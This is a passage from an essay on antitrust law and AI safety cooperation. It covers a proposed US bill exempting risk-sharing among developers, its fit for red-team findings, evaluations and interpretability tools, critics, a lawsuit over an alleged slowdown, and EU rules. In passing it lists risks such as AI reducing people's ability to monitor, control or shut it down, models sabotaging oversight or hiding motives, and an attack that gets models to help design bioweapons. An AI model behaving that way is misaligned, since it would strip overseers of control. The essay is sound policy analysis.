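4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
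5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating one of these risks or benefiting one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information and assistance on these risks, including software, hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They wouldn't need the department's approval, and the notice would stay secret.

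To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to act in good faith, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did could serve another purpose. A recipient could use the information only for security and would need internal controls to limit other uses. Like the Forum's own rule, these limits should reduce *k*, the provider's competitive loss. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had probably met the good-faith and purpose tests. A court could still stop an arrangement that met them if the government showed that the arrangement was likely to increase the overall risk.

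Some arrangements that would help in a volunteer's dilemma might fall outside the exemption for exchanges, which doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. Developers that cut off a member for never contributing might appear to be boycotting it. Developers that compare what a tool would cost each of them, so that the one with the lowest cost can build it, would be exchanging a kind of cost information. The sponsors probably had ordinary commercial boycotts and prices in mind, but a cautious lawyer might want clearer wording.

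The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Neither effort seems to have produced a law by the autumn. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies' requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Antitrust experts were still debating the idea in November.

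### Would it cover a warning, a test or a tool?

The bill fits **red-team findings** best. If a developer discovered an attack that makes every company's model help design a biological weapon, it could describe the attack to its rivals and lend them engineers to repair their models. If the companies agreed to hold back new models until the repair was ready, they would have to notify the Justice Department first. An attack that only makes a chatbot insult customers doesn't involve any of the six risks, so developers that shared it would have to rely on existing law.

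Whether competition law stops developers from sharing an evaluation suite depends on what the suite tests. Covered risks include a model knowing how to make weapons or sabotaging human oversight, but usually not flattery or made-up facts. Anthropic's Petri tests for both deception and flattery, so developers that built a similar suite together might have to separate the two kinds of test to keep their protection. They would also have to give notice if they agreed not to release any model that failed.

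An interpretability tool is the hardest case. A tool that uncovers a model's hidden motives helps prevent loss of control, the fourth risk, and the bill counts software and hardware as assistance. But the same tool may help a developer find out why its model gives customers wrong answers. The more uses a tool has, the harder it is to prove that the developers built it together only for security. A recipient that used the tool to improve an ordinary product would lose its own protection. The bill's protection is therefore least certain for expensive general tools, for which sharing the cost would save the most.

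### Is an exemption needed?

Supporters of the bill cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Some doubt remained, so Congress wrote an exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Just Security article argues that the exemption made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal. It also argues that agency guidance alone wouldn't protect AI companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. The article is not neutral, because it was written by people who developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

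*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, credits the 2015 law with a decade of successful sharing. The bill's supporters include Google and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that companies lose their excuse for staying silent once they can coordinate without legal risk.

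The record since 2015 shows that companies may not share information even when the law allows it. In 2018, with the exemption already in force, far more organisations received threat information through Automated Indicator Sharing than supplied any. Clearer law can help developers that want to cooperate, but a developer that would lose 2 by writing an incident report would still lose 2 if the report were clearly legal.

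The 2015 law has also needed temporary extensions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that the latest extension would expire in December 2026 and that 35 industry groups wanted Congress to renew the protections. The AI bill has no expiry date, so it would be more useful for projects that take several years.

Critics of an exemption think existing law is enough, or suspect the companies' motives. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the large companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

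The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether competitors need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. But the question was about slowing down, so the answers are less relevant to building a test together.

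One of the Chamber's experts argued that a 1978 Supreme Court decision probably prevents courts from excusing harm to competition on the grounds that it brings other benefits, such as safety. In that case, engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Just Security agrees that safety arguments do badly in such cases. If they are right, existing law can't protect an agreement to slow AI development merely because it makes AI safer. A jointly built test doesn't need that defence, because it hardly restricts competition. Therefore, the critics' claim that existing law is enough is much stronger for shared tools than for an agreed slowdown.

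An exemption for slowdowns could also protect a cartel. Suppose a three-month delay would save each company 3 units in computing costs and leave customers 10 units worse off. The companies would want the delay even if it did nothing for safety. Under the bill, they would have to prove their motives if somebody sued, but they would hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models were.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

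On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

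The plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. According to the Associated Press's report on the lawsuit, they also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the pressure not to slow down alone. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express similar opinions in public.

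Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The bill wouldn't have protected an agreement like the alleged one unless the companies had notified the Justice Department first.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Their argument also doesn't apply to a shared safety tool, which takes nothing away from subscribers. The lawsuit could still make sharing harder. If the same companies meet to discuss a tool, a plaintiff might later argue that they used the meeting to agree on how fast to develop AI, so the companies' lawyers may prefer that they not meet.

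### Joint research in Europe

European Union rules openly favour some joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 regulation which says that such research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. That description fits a project where one developer writes interpretability software and another trains the components more closely than one where two developers with similar teams split the cost.

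Felstead also notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. When a law sets the same minimum for every developer, they don't have to agree on one, so there is no such agreement for a court to examine. They may still need to agree on who builds the tests.
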